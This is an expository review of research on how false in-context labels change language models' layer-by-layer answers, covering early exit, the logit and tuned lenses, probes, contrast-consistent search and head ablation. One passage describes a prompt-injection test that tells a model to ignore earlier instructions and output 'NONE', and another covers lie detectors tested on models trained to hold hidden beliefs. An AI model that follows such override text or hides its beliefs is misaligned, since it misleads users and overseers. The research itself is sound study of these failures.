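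Zhou and colleagues also derived a condition under which patience improves accuracy in a two-class task. Their proof multiplies the error rates of successive classifiers, which assumes that the errors are independent. However, *Zero Time Waste* describes a network's internal classifiers as heavily correlated, and correlated classifiers can easily agree on a wrong answer. This may be one reason why the best patience was 6 or 7 in the real model but about 3 in Zhou and colleagues' simulations, which used independent errors. *Early Exiting with Ensemble Internal Classifiers* (2021) counts the votes of all classifiers so far, consecutive or not, but shared errors can lead to wrong answers under this rule too.

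### Early exit in large language models

Large language models can exit early at a different layer for each token they generate. In work on reasoning models, such as *Know When to Stop* (2026), "early exit" can also mean cutting the written reasoning short, which is a separate technique.

Skipping layers seems to save little in recent models that were not specially trained for it. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) applied the model's own output step to each layer and stopped once the result was similar enough to the final layer's. Because this rule needs the final output in advance, no working system could use it, and its savings should be close to the most that such methods can achieve. With a loss of at most five points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 2 7B from 2023 skipped 4.7% of its layers and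 Llama 3 8B from 2024 skipped 0.2%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 2025 skipped 7.3%, so newer models do not always skip less. Each test used only 100 questions. Larger models were generally better suited to early exit, and instruction tuning made a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model less suited to it.

These small savings are not evidence against destructive overthinking. A rule that stops only when a layer resembles the final layer will skip a different, better answer from an earlier layer. Wei, Du and colleagues also used no demonstrations, so their models had no false labels to copy.

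Models trained for early exit can save more computation, but they lose accuracy. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) describes a model of about one billion parameters that runs its block of layers twice. On standard few-shot tasks, it averaged 48.8% at the intermediate exit and 54.0% at the end. An ordinary model twice its size averaged 57.3%.

### What carries over to false demonstrations

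Halawi and colleagues took the term "overthinking" from Kaya and colleagues, but they used intermediate predictions to study how an answer develops rather than to save time. In both settings, the last layer does not always give the best answer, and comparing layers can show where a model loses a correct answer.

The standard for a right answer is harder to apply to language models than to image classifiers. A photograph of a banana belongs to the same class in training and in use, so a classifier that changes its answer to "ice cream" fails at the task it was trained for. A language model is trained to predict text, so when it makes a late change to the flipped label, the change is destructive for someone who wants a review classified, but the label may still be a good prediction of the next word.

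Researchers can also ask a language model the same question after correct and after false demonstrations and compare the layers, a comparison that Kaya and colleagues did not have for ordinary images. They need both versions because Halawi and colleagues found that stopping early often improved accuracy after correct demonstrations too. A better answer at an earlier layer therefore does not by itself show that the late layers copied a false label.

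The read-outs also differ in training. An internal classifier learns from labelled examples how to find the class in its own layer, whereas the logit lens has no such training and its output step fits only the last layer. A poor logit-lens score may therefore mean that the layer lacks the answer, or that it holds the answer in a form the output step cannot use. The method in *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) also needs no training, but it passes the intermediate state through the remaining layers with only the prompt's start token for context. Its predictions are substantially better than those from direct decoding, which is a reason to take the second explanation seriously. The drawback of a trained classifier is that, having learned the true labels, it might still find them in a layer from which the model itself would go on to give the flipped label.

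An unsuitable read-out probably does not fully explain overthinking on false demonstrations. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) found the effect on all eight of their classification datasets, using a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training to make its intermediate layers more useful. The early layers often gave wrong answers with high confidence, so the researchers let the model stop under a confidence rule only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

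## Answers decoded from intermediate layers

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to read an answer from each layer of a language model. It applies the model's output step to that layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post about GPT-2.

### The logit lens

For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the lens computes the logits at layer $\ell$ as

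$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}\left(h_\ell^{(n)}\right)$$

Here $h_\ell^{(n)}$ is the residual stream at the last token after layer $\ell$, a vector of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2. LayerNorm, the rescaling before the output step, subtracts the mean of these numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each one by learned amounts. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the result into one logit for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). When $\ell = L$, the number of layers, the formula gives the model's actual output.

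Later layers only add to the stream, so reading layer $\ell$ gives the same answer as running the whole model with the outputs of all later layers set to zero. Suppose that after layer 16 the logit of "Negative" is 1.5 higher than the logit of "Positive" for a hostile review. If the remaining layers add 2.5 more to "Positive" than to "Negative", the model answers "Positive", although the lens gives "Negative" at layer 16. (The numbers are invented and leave out the rescaling.)

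The lens is not guaranteed to produce anything readable. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, but the output step would then decode the intermediate states into nonsense. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to its input, so a layer can easily leave the existing representation as it is. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

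In GPT-2, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes simple predictions, such as a word of the right type. Later layers refined these predictions, often coming close to the final one well before the last layer. In one test passage, from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the words "model with 175" are followed by "billion", but middle layers predicted "million" and the model's final prediction was a comma.

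Another example in the post involves copying. A short text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began the same phrase again. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top guess only in the very last layers. A copied word can therefore appear late even when copying it is right, so the late appearance of a false label does not by itself show that something has gone wrong.

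The logit lens works better on some models than on others. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that it gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM or GPT-Neo.

### Where the two accuracies diverge

Halawi and colleagues applied the lens at the position where the answer should come and computed the calibrated accuracy for every layer. They located the critical layer, where the accuracies after correct and false demonstrations separate, at the first layer at which the accuracy gap reaches half of its final value:

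$$\ell^* = \min\left\{\ell : g_\ell \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_L\right\}$$

where $g_\ell$ is the accuracy gap at layer $\ell$. On SST-2, for instance, GPT-J ends with 86.7% after correct demonstrations and 33.6% after permuted ones. The final gap is 53.1 points, so the critical layer is the first one with a gap of at least 26.6 points.

For GPT-J, the accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The corresponding ranges were layers 20 to 24 for GPT-2 XL and 10 to 13 for GPT-NeoX.

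The definition yields a critical layer for every model with a gap at the final layer, even if the gap grows by the same small amount at each layer. The better evidence for a sharp break is that its position varies by only a few layers across datasets as different as film reviews and encyclopedia articles. The gap can also widen without false demonstrations lowering accuracy, if correct demonstrations begin to help while accuracy after false ones stays level. That would not be overthinking, which requires accuracy after false demonstrations to fall.

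The similar accuracy of both kinds of prompt in the early layers also needs careful interpretation. Averaged over the 14 datasets, the gap emerged as the label words were becoming probable next tokens. Before that, the lens is comparing labels that all have low probability, and the labels in the prompt cannot show much effect before the model reaches the stage of choosing a label.

Early exit also helped when the demonstrations had random or half-correct labels. As the share of wrong labels rose from 20 to 40, 60 and 80%, GPT-J's layer-by-layer curves moved smoothly from the all-correct pattern to the all-wrong one.

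### Accuracy at a fixed earlier layer

Halawi and colleagues measured overthinking by picking one exit layer per model and comparing its accuracy with the full model's on 16 datasets, the 14 ordinary ones plus two toy tasks. The last column gives the number of datasets on which the exit layer did better than the full model when the demonstrations had permuted labels.

| Model | Layers in the model | Critical layers | Exit after layer | Datasets improved |
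|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 20 to 24 | 30 | 12 of 16 |
| GPT-J | 28 | 13 to 14 | 16 | 15 of 16 |
| GPT-NeoX | 44 | 10 to 13 | 32 | 12 of 16 |

Among the models added later, an early exit beat the full model on all 16 datasets for Llama 2 7B but on only 11 for Pythia-12B. If the exit layer and the last layer were equally good, the exit layer would still win on 11 or more of the 16 datasets about one time in ten.

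A gain of half a point adds as much to such a count as a gain of 30 points. Average calibrated accuracy on the 14 ordinary datasets, in percent, shows how much the models differ.

| Model | False, full model | False, early exit | Correct, full model | Correct, early exit | Final gap | Gap at exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 28.1 | 16.3 |
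| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 | 16.1 |

Early exit raised GPT-J's accuracy by 10.3 points after false demonstrations and lowered it by 1.5 after correct ones, as one would expect if its late layers apply the false labels. For GPT-NeoX, early exit raised accuracy by less than a point under either condition, so the gap between the two conditions barely changed. That gap had opened some 20 layers before the exit, about a quarter of the way through the model, and the remaining layers hardly changed the result. The claim that false labels take effect late, and that a better answer was available shortly before, therefore fits GPT-J well but GPT-NeoX poorly.

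Even in GPT-J, more than half of the gap was already present at layer 16. Zeroing only the attention heads after that layer, while keeping the MLPs, gave nearly the same accuracy after false demonstrations (47.6%). This result led the researchers to look for the heads responsible.

### The choice of exit layer

Halawi and colleagues don't mention using separate data to choose the exit layers. If they picked each layer after seeing how all the layers performed, the comparison favours early exit, because the best of several dozen layers will look good partly by luck. They also used different exit layers for the same model in different parts of their analysis. For GPT-NeoX, exiting at layer 32 improved performance on 12 datasets, while exiting at a different layer in another part of the analysis improved it on 14.

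This kind of selection cannot explain the results for GPT-J. The researchers used a single exit layer for all 16 datasets, so they had only 27 earlier layers to choose from, and chance differences between layers would not produce an average gain of 10 points. Selection could easily explain a gain of 0.9 points, however. With 1,000 prompts, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three points either way on each dataset.

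They also report that on every dataset, some earlier layer of GPT-2 XL and of GPT-NeoX did at least as well as the last one. This is weaker evidence than the result for a fixed layer, because GPT-2 XL has 47 earlier layers, and the highest of 47 noisy measurements will usually match or exceed one more measurement even if performance doesn't decline in the final layers.

### How good the intermediate answers are

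Early answers can be more accurate than final ones but still often wrong. This selection of results shows that GPT-J's accuracy recovers greatly on some datasets and not at all on others (calibrated accuracy in percent, with exit after layer 16).

| Dataset | Guessing | False, full model | False, early exit | Correct, full model | Correct, early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 50 | 33.6 | 63.0 | 86.7 | 84.7 |
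| Financial PhraseBank | 33 | 35.2 | 66.3 | 75.4 | 83.8 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 7 | 56.0 | 73.3 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| RTE (inference) | 50 | 52.5 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 63.3 |
| TREC (question types) | 17 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| Ethos (hate speech) | 50 | 30.9 | 38.0 | 71.1 | 64.3 |
| SICK (inference) | 33 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 62.8 | 65.2 |

On SST-2, the full model did worse than guessing after demonstrations with flipped labels, so its answers leaned towards the reversed rule. The answers decoded at layer 16 still leaned towards the true rule. On Ethos, which asks whether a comment is hate speech, accuracy was higher at layer 16 than at the final layer but still well below guessing, so the false labels had already pushed the answers towards the reversed rule by then. SICK was the only one of the 14 datasets on which early exit did not help GPT-J.

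Guessing would average about 37% over the 14 datasets. After false demonstrations, GPT-J's final output was therefore close to guessing, while its answers at layer 16 were about 11 points above it. With correct demonstrations, the full model scored almost 29 points above guessing. Halawi and colleagues initially conjectured that a model given harmful context "knows" the right answer but gives the wrong one. The results for film reviews and financial news are compatible with this. On many of the other tasks, the answers decoded from layer 16 are too inaccurate to call knowledge, though the layer may hold information that the lens can't read.

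Early exit sometimes helped after correct demonstrations too. It raised GPT-J's accuracy by 8.4 points on Financial PhraseBank and by 4.6 on RTE. Part of the improvement after false demonstrations on these datasets therefore arises because exiting at layer 16 helps regardless of whether the labels are false. Subtracting that part leaves 22.6 of the 31.0 points on Financial PhraseBank, but only 3.6 of the 8.2 on RTE.

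According to Halawi and colleagues, exiting at the critical layer after correct demonstrations improved accuracy on a majority of datasets for all models. The table shows more mixed results for a later exit: exiting after layer 16 improved GPT-J on only 5 of the 14 datasets. The researchers also mention a net benefit for GPT-2 XL from removing its late layers. Its accuracy improved on 8 of the 14 datasets, but its average fell slightly, from 54.2% to 53.7%. They suggest that predicting text and classifying examples may conflict, so that a model's last layers improve its text prediction but make its classification somewhat worse.

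Accuracy in the early layers depends partly on calibration. Without it, accuracy in these layers fell to chance on some datasets, because a layer would predict the same label for nearly every input. Even without calibration, early exit was often more accurate than the full model.

### The effect of the label words

The middle layers can favour the true label only if the model already associates the label words with the classes. To test this, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" on SST-2 with "A" and "B", then flipped the letters. Accuracy again fell in the late layers. Early exit improved accuracy to no better than chance, whereas with the original words it beat chance. They conclude that the model does more than learn a new name for each class, since otherwise the two sets of labels would have produced the same accuracy curves.

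The experiment also shows that accuracy can decline in the late layers without the model making an error. Only the demonstrations give "A" and "B" their meaning, so in the flipped version "A" stands for a hostile review. A model that answers "A" for such a review has learned the code correctly, but its answer counts as wrong. This evidence suggests that the model applies the prompt's mapping in its late layers, and whether this makes its answer worse depends on the label words.

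Results for 15 SST-2 prompt formats fit this reading. With flipped labels, accuracy rose and then declined through the layers in ten of them, all of which use either "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad" as labels. Of the four formats that did not show this pattern, one uses "Yes" and "No", one uses "True" and "False", and two use star ratings of 0 and 5 in different layouts. Accuracy with the remaining format, which uses "liked" and "hated", was poor even after correct demonstrations.

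A word like "good" matches the tone of a favourable review, while "Yes" is right only as an answer to the question "Positive Review?". The middle layers may therefore supply a word that suits the text before the model has identified the task, which would be a simpler ability than solving the task and then discarding the solution. This cannot fully explain the results, because GPT-J also reached 60.7% at layer 16 after false demonstrations on RTE, which asks whether a statement follows from a passage and uses "True" and "False" as answers.

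In a preliminary test, the researchers used a direct command instead of false labels, starting the prompt with an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and output "NONE". On eight tasks, exiting at layer 20 did better than running the full GPT-NeoX, and in some cases better than GPT-NeoX without any demonstrations. Misleading text in the prompt can thus spoil a better intermediate answer even when there is no pattern of wrong labels to copy.

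### Uniform labels in Llama-3.2-1B

Liu used the logit lens on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, and reported a stronger version of the effect. The task was again to label descriptions of dogs. In one condition all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", and in the other the labels were balanced.

| Layers | All labels "cat" | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 | About 100% | About 100% |
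| From 14 | 0% | 49% at the end |

The two conditions first diverged at layer 3, converged near 100%, and separated again after layer 11. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer in its middle layers regardless of the labels, and that its upper layers then override that answer.

This account does not explain why accuracy also fell by half after layer 11 in the balanced condition, which had no uniform label to copy. Something in the upper layers lowers the score of "dog" even with good demonstrations, and uniform labels make the decline larger.

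The accuracy again covers only dogs and is not calibrated, so two very different middle layers could give the same reported result, as an invented example shows.

| What the middle layer does | Dogs correct | Cats correct | Both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes dogs from cats | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefers "dog" for every description | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Liu notes that the untrained lens has known limitations, but argues that comparing the conditions cancels any systematic bias because both use the same lens and target word. That reasoning supports conclusions about differences between conditions. At layers 9 to 11, however, both conditions score 100%, and the argument depends on that score itself, which a bias toward "dog" in both conditions could produce. Running the lens on descriptions of cats after eight "dog" labels would show whether it did, but Liu reports no such run.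 This objection applies less to the calibrated accuracies of Halawi and colleagues.

Liu relies on activation patching for the causal claim. Patching replaces an internal activation in one run with the matching activation from another. Here it inserted attention outputs from a run with balanced labels into the run with uniform labels, at the last token and for the same description. The measure of success is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

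$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{uniform}}}{P_{\text{balanced}} - P_{\text{uniform}}}$$

where $P$ is the probability of "dog". In Llama-3.2-1B, patching layers 9, 14 and 15 together recovered 42%, and adding layers 7 and 10 raised this to 89%. In Pythia-1B, which also has 16 layers, layers 7, 10 and 11 recovered 98%, and layer 7 alone 48%.

These results are good evidence that the uniform labels influence the answer through attention. But they don't support a clean division between middle layers that compute the answer and upper layers that override it. Patching layers 7, 9 and 10 of Llama has a large effect, even though these layers are before or within the range where lens accuracy is about 100% in both conditions, so the labels must already be affecting the computation there. This effect doesn't change accuracy as long as "dog" still scores even slightly higher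 than "cat".

Uniform labels may also take effect in earlier layers than permuted ones, because a head can copy "cat" without first finding a demonstration of the same class. Halawi and colleagues suspect that the information a head needs to copy permuted labels is absent before the critical layers.

The layer-by-layer evidence so far comes from models that are small and fairly old by current standards. The largest, GPT-NeoX, has 20 billion parameters and dates from 2022. Halawi and colleagues mention that Belrose and colleagues found overthinking in other models, such as BLOOM-560M, using a trained version of the lens. The modified Llama 3 8B in which Wynn and colleagues found overthinking dates from 2024, as does Llama-3.2-1B. Liu reports only final answers for Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model whose final accuracy on dogs fell to zero with uniform labels, so it is unknown whether any earlier layer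 favoured "dog".

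## How far intermediate decoding shows what a model knows

Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model knows the correct answer but gives a different one. Decoding a correct answer from a middle layer is not enough to establish this, because the decoding method may supply part of the answer or pick up a signal that the later layers do not use.

### Calibration and label words

Without calibration, accuracy in GPT-J's early layers was much noisier and sometimes no better than guessing, because one label can be the most probable at a layer for nearly every input. Such a layer may still carry information about the class, but if its most probable label for a hostile review is "Positive", saying that the model already knows the review is hostile would be an overstatement.

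The model may also have had the answer in the four SST-2 prompt formats where accuracy does not rise and then fall across layers. The logit lens only compares the scores of the label words, and a layer might represent a review as negative before later layers turn this into "No" or a rating of 0. Checking this would require looking for a representation of sentiment that does not depend on the label words.

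### Why a probe is weaker evidence than the lens

A probe can do this. It is a classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations, using inputs whose labels they know. For two classes, a linear probe computes

$$p(h) = \sigma(\theta^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at that layer, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training chooses the direction $\theta$ and the offset $b$.

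One can write the calibrated logit lens in nearly the same form. If the probabilities of the two labels are scaled to add up to one, the lens answers "Positive" when

$$(w_{\text{Positive}} - w_{\text{Negative}})^\top\, \text{LayerNorm}(h) > \gamma$$

where $w_{\text{Positive}}$ and $w_{\text{Negative}}$ are the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. The model's own weights fix the direction, and calibration chooses only the threshold $\gamma$.

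A probe has far more freedom. Given the 1,600 numbers in each activation of the largest GPT-2, it could reproduce almost any labelling of 1,000 reviews, even a random one. Testing the probe on new reviews would expose such memorising. But the activations may still carry traces of words such as "dreck", and the probe can learn from its labelled examples that these words go with hostile reviews. It then gives the right answer even if the model never represented the review as hostile. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the answer can be computed from the layer. Halawi and colleagues consider this a low bar when the task is easy and the activations have many dimensions.

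They consider high lens accuracy more meaningful than high probe accuracy because the lens reads the answer along a direction that the model later decodes from. If a layer has high lens accuracy, a probe can also do well there, since it could learn the same direction, but a layer where a probe does well may still have low lens accuracy.

However, lens accuracy at layer 16 of GPT-J does not by itself show that layers 17 to 28 use the signal as an answer. The model applies its output step only after layer 28, and the layers before that may use the same direction for something else. Testing this requires changing the signal and observing the output.

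### The tuned lens

The tuned lens lies between a probe and the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues developed it in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* because the logit lens can misread intermediate states. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, for instance, the logit lens's top prediction was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

The logit lens was also biased toward some words. The researchers averaged its predictions over many positions and compared them with the average final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the smallest they compared, differed from those of the 12-billion-parameter version by only 0.0068 bits.

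The researchers give two main causes. The logit lens sets the contributions of all later layers to zero, although those contributions may have a large average that the output step relies on. The model may also represent the same feature differently at different depths. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned translator at each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

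The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's representation into the one the output step expects. Belrose and colleagues trained both on general text to minimise

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

where $p$ is the model's final prediction, $q_\ell$ is the lens's prediction at layer $\ell$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The target is the model's own output, so the translator never sees the true labels of a classification task and cannot learn the task from them.

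A trained read-out might still rely on features that the model ignores. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the residual stream that most influenced the lens, then erased each one inside the model and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction strongly influenced the lens but only weakly influenced the model. This is better causal evidence than a probe's accuracy, though it concerns predictions on ordinary text rather than the labels a model predicts after false demonstrations.

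The tuned lens also allowed tests for overthinking in models on which the logit lens fails. In BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, calibrated accuracy after false demonstrations peaked at an early layer and then fell to chance. The published example is SICK, a three-class inference task on which early exit did not help GPT-J. Accuracy peaked at around 40 to 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. Overthinking is therefore not specific to the logit lens, but accuracy below 50% is weak evidence that the model knows the answers. The replication is not fully independent, because Halawi and Steinhardt took part in both studies.

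A translator learns from ordinary text which final predictions usually follow a given intermediate state. If it decodes "Negative" after false demonstrations, the state may only resemble those that usually lead to "Negative", and the model may not have settled on that answer for this prompt.

### Forming a set of options and choosing between them

A prediction decoded from a middle layer may also be provisional. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the first layer of Pythia, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third at the last layer. Later layers changed almost 80% of these early predictions.

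Gupta and colleagues describe the tuned lens's early predictions as statistical guesses. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers instead, which they attribute to its failure to decode those layers. When they retrained the tuned lens with the weight of the token "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still one of its most common early predictions.

An early prediction may come from the lens rather than the model. When a layer carries little information about the next token, a lens trained to match the final output does best by predicting common words, and its constant term $b_\ell$ can produce these predictions without any contribution from the layer. The prediction may then show only that the lens could decode little from that layer.

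The classification results are more relevant to false demonstrations. With four ordinary demonstrations per prompt, the possible answers rose to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the model's layers, and the choice between them came later. On film reviews, Pythia-6.9B ranked "positive" first on average until the last layer.

A patching experiment supports this division without using the lens. The researchers took the activation at the answer position from a film review prompt and inserted it at the same layer of a run on an unrelated multiple-choice question. Pythia still answered with one of the letters A to D when the replacement was in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when the replacement was in a later layer. The tuned lens predicted the layer of this change well in three of the four models. It failed on Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" ranked among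 the top words for film reviews although it was not an option.

This division fits the finding that GPT-J's accuracy gap appears as the label words become probable. A correct answer decoded around that point may be only temporarily more probable, before the model has finished comparing the possible answers. If so, later layers would not have to suppress settled knowledge.

The layer may still contain information about the true class even though Pythia tends to rank "positive" higher, because an average rank does not measure whether the layer separates good reviews from bad ones.

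### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid relying on the model's output step or on human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts that differ only in the answer. For "Are cats mammals?", $x^+$ ends in "Yes" and $x^-$ ends in "No". A linear probe gives each text a probability of being true.

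Before training, the method subtracts the average activation of all "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts. This keeps the probe from simply detecting the last word. Training then minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence term stops the probe from doing this by answering 0.5 to everything, as these invented values show.

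| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The first two rows have the same loss, so the objective does not determine which side means "true". Burns and colleagues measured accuracy under both assignments and kept the higher figure. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' calibrated zero-shot answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

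"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested whether CCS could find answers that a model's output missed by placing seven questions with absurd answers before each prompt. One answer claimed that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The table gives accuracy in percent. The averages above leave out T0 because its training included nine of the ten datasets.

| Model | Zero-shot, no prefix | Zero-shot, with prefix | CCS, no prefix | CCS, with prefix |
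|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 |

The case for hidden knowledge rests on UnifiedQA. The prefix made the model's own answers 9.5 points less accurate, while CCS stayed about as accurate as before. CCS used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input. When Burns and colleagues applied CCS to the decoder, which writes the answer, the prefix lowered the accuracy of CCS from 81.0% to 73.5%. The loss thus appeared closer to the output, much as it does in overthinking.

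It is less clear that UnifiedQA was imitating false answers. Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have lowered accuracy. They also found that the prefix with false answers changed the most probable next tokens for film reviews from "positive" and "negative" to irrelevant tokens, many of them numbers like those in the prefix. They take this as some evidence of imitation, but UnifiedQA could copy the form of the earlier answers without copying their falsehood. The prefix contained no flipped review labels to copy, and GPT-J, the model with the clearest overthinking, even answered slightly better with it.

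### What the consistency objective can find

Logical consistency is not special to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 if it does not, and set

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

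Suppose a probe sets one of the two probabilities to one and the other to zero according to a property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of words. The probabilities then always add up to one, and both terms of the loss are zero. Farquhar and colleagues' proof does not show that training will find such a probe, or that such a probe can be linear, so they also ran experiments.

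One experiment added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film review prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS identified the sentiment no better than chance, while many of its probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice on whether the review was positive. CCS mostly recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which may have made her opinion unusually prominent. An instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt used a more emphatic statement.

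Flipped labels would be an even harder case for CCS. In a two-class task, a probe for the true label and a probe for the flipped label split the reviews into the same two groups and differ only in which group they label true. The CCS objective doesn't determine which group that should be, and choosing the more accurate option requires the true labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that combined statements could show which group is true, because "A and B" must be false if A and B have opposite truth values. That would require the model to also represent the truth of combined statements.

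Later work also casts doubt on how much the consistency objective contributes. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) notes that one would expect such consistency of any binary variable. In the original experiments, using the direction along which the paired activations differed most averaged 70.1% accuracy, about a point less than CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found that CCS accuracy varied greatly between layers. Even at its best layer, CCS scored 63.0% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 90.9% for the paper's own unsupervised method.

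### Lie detectors and simulated beliefs

To test whether a read-out reveals what a model believes, researchers need models whose beliefs they can establish independently. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. He compared four lie detectors, two of them probes on activations. When prompts told 31 open-weight models (2 billion to 1 trillion parameters) to lie, all four detectors did better on the more capable models. But on the 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, both probes and a detector based on output probabilities were much less accurate. The fourth detector, which read the written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a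 model believes.

When a model plays a character, it is also unclear whether a probe detects the model's beliefs or the character's. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when true and false answers came from the same character.

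After a run of flipped labels, a model may be labeling reviews as an imagined annotator would, one who uses "Positive" for hostile reviews. A probe that tracks the annotator's view would then classify the flipped label as true. The logit lens avoids part of this problem because it measures the scores of particular words and is not meant to detect truth. For the same reason, a high score for the right word at layer 16 is not enough to show that the model believes it.

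## Removing the attention heads that copy wrong labels

Lens readings show at which layers GPT-J's answers turn towards the false labels, but they cannot show which components cause this. To find out, Halawi and colleagues zeroed chosen components and measured how accuracy changed. They first zeroed all the late attention heads or all the late MLPs at once, then narrowed the search to five heads in GPT-J.

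### Late heads and late MLPs

Early exit removes both the attention heads and the MLPs of every later layer. To separate their effects, Halawi and colleagues zeroed only the heads or only the MLPs after each model's exit layer (30 for GPT-2 XL, 16 for GPT-J and 32 for GPT-NeoX). The table gives average calibrated accuracy on the 14 ordinary datasets, in percent.

| Model | Labels | Full model | Without late heads | Without late MLPs | Without late layers |
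|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Permuted | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | Correct | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | Permuted | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-J | Correct | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | Permuted | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

In GPT-J, removing the late heads produced nearly all of the gain from early exit under permuted labels, whereas removing the late MLPs raised accuracy only from 37.4% to 38.0%. The pattern was similar but smaller in GPT-2 XL, where removing the heads raised accuracy by 4.1 points and removing the MLPs raised it by 0.9.

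GPT-NeoX is an exception. Removing its late heads changed accuracy under permuted labels from 45.2% to 44.4%, which is within the sampling error. Removing its late MLPs narrowed the accuracy gap from 16.5 to 12.0 points, but only because accuracy after correct demonstrations fell by 4.9 points.

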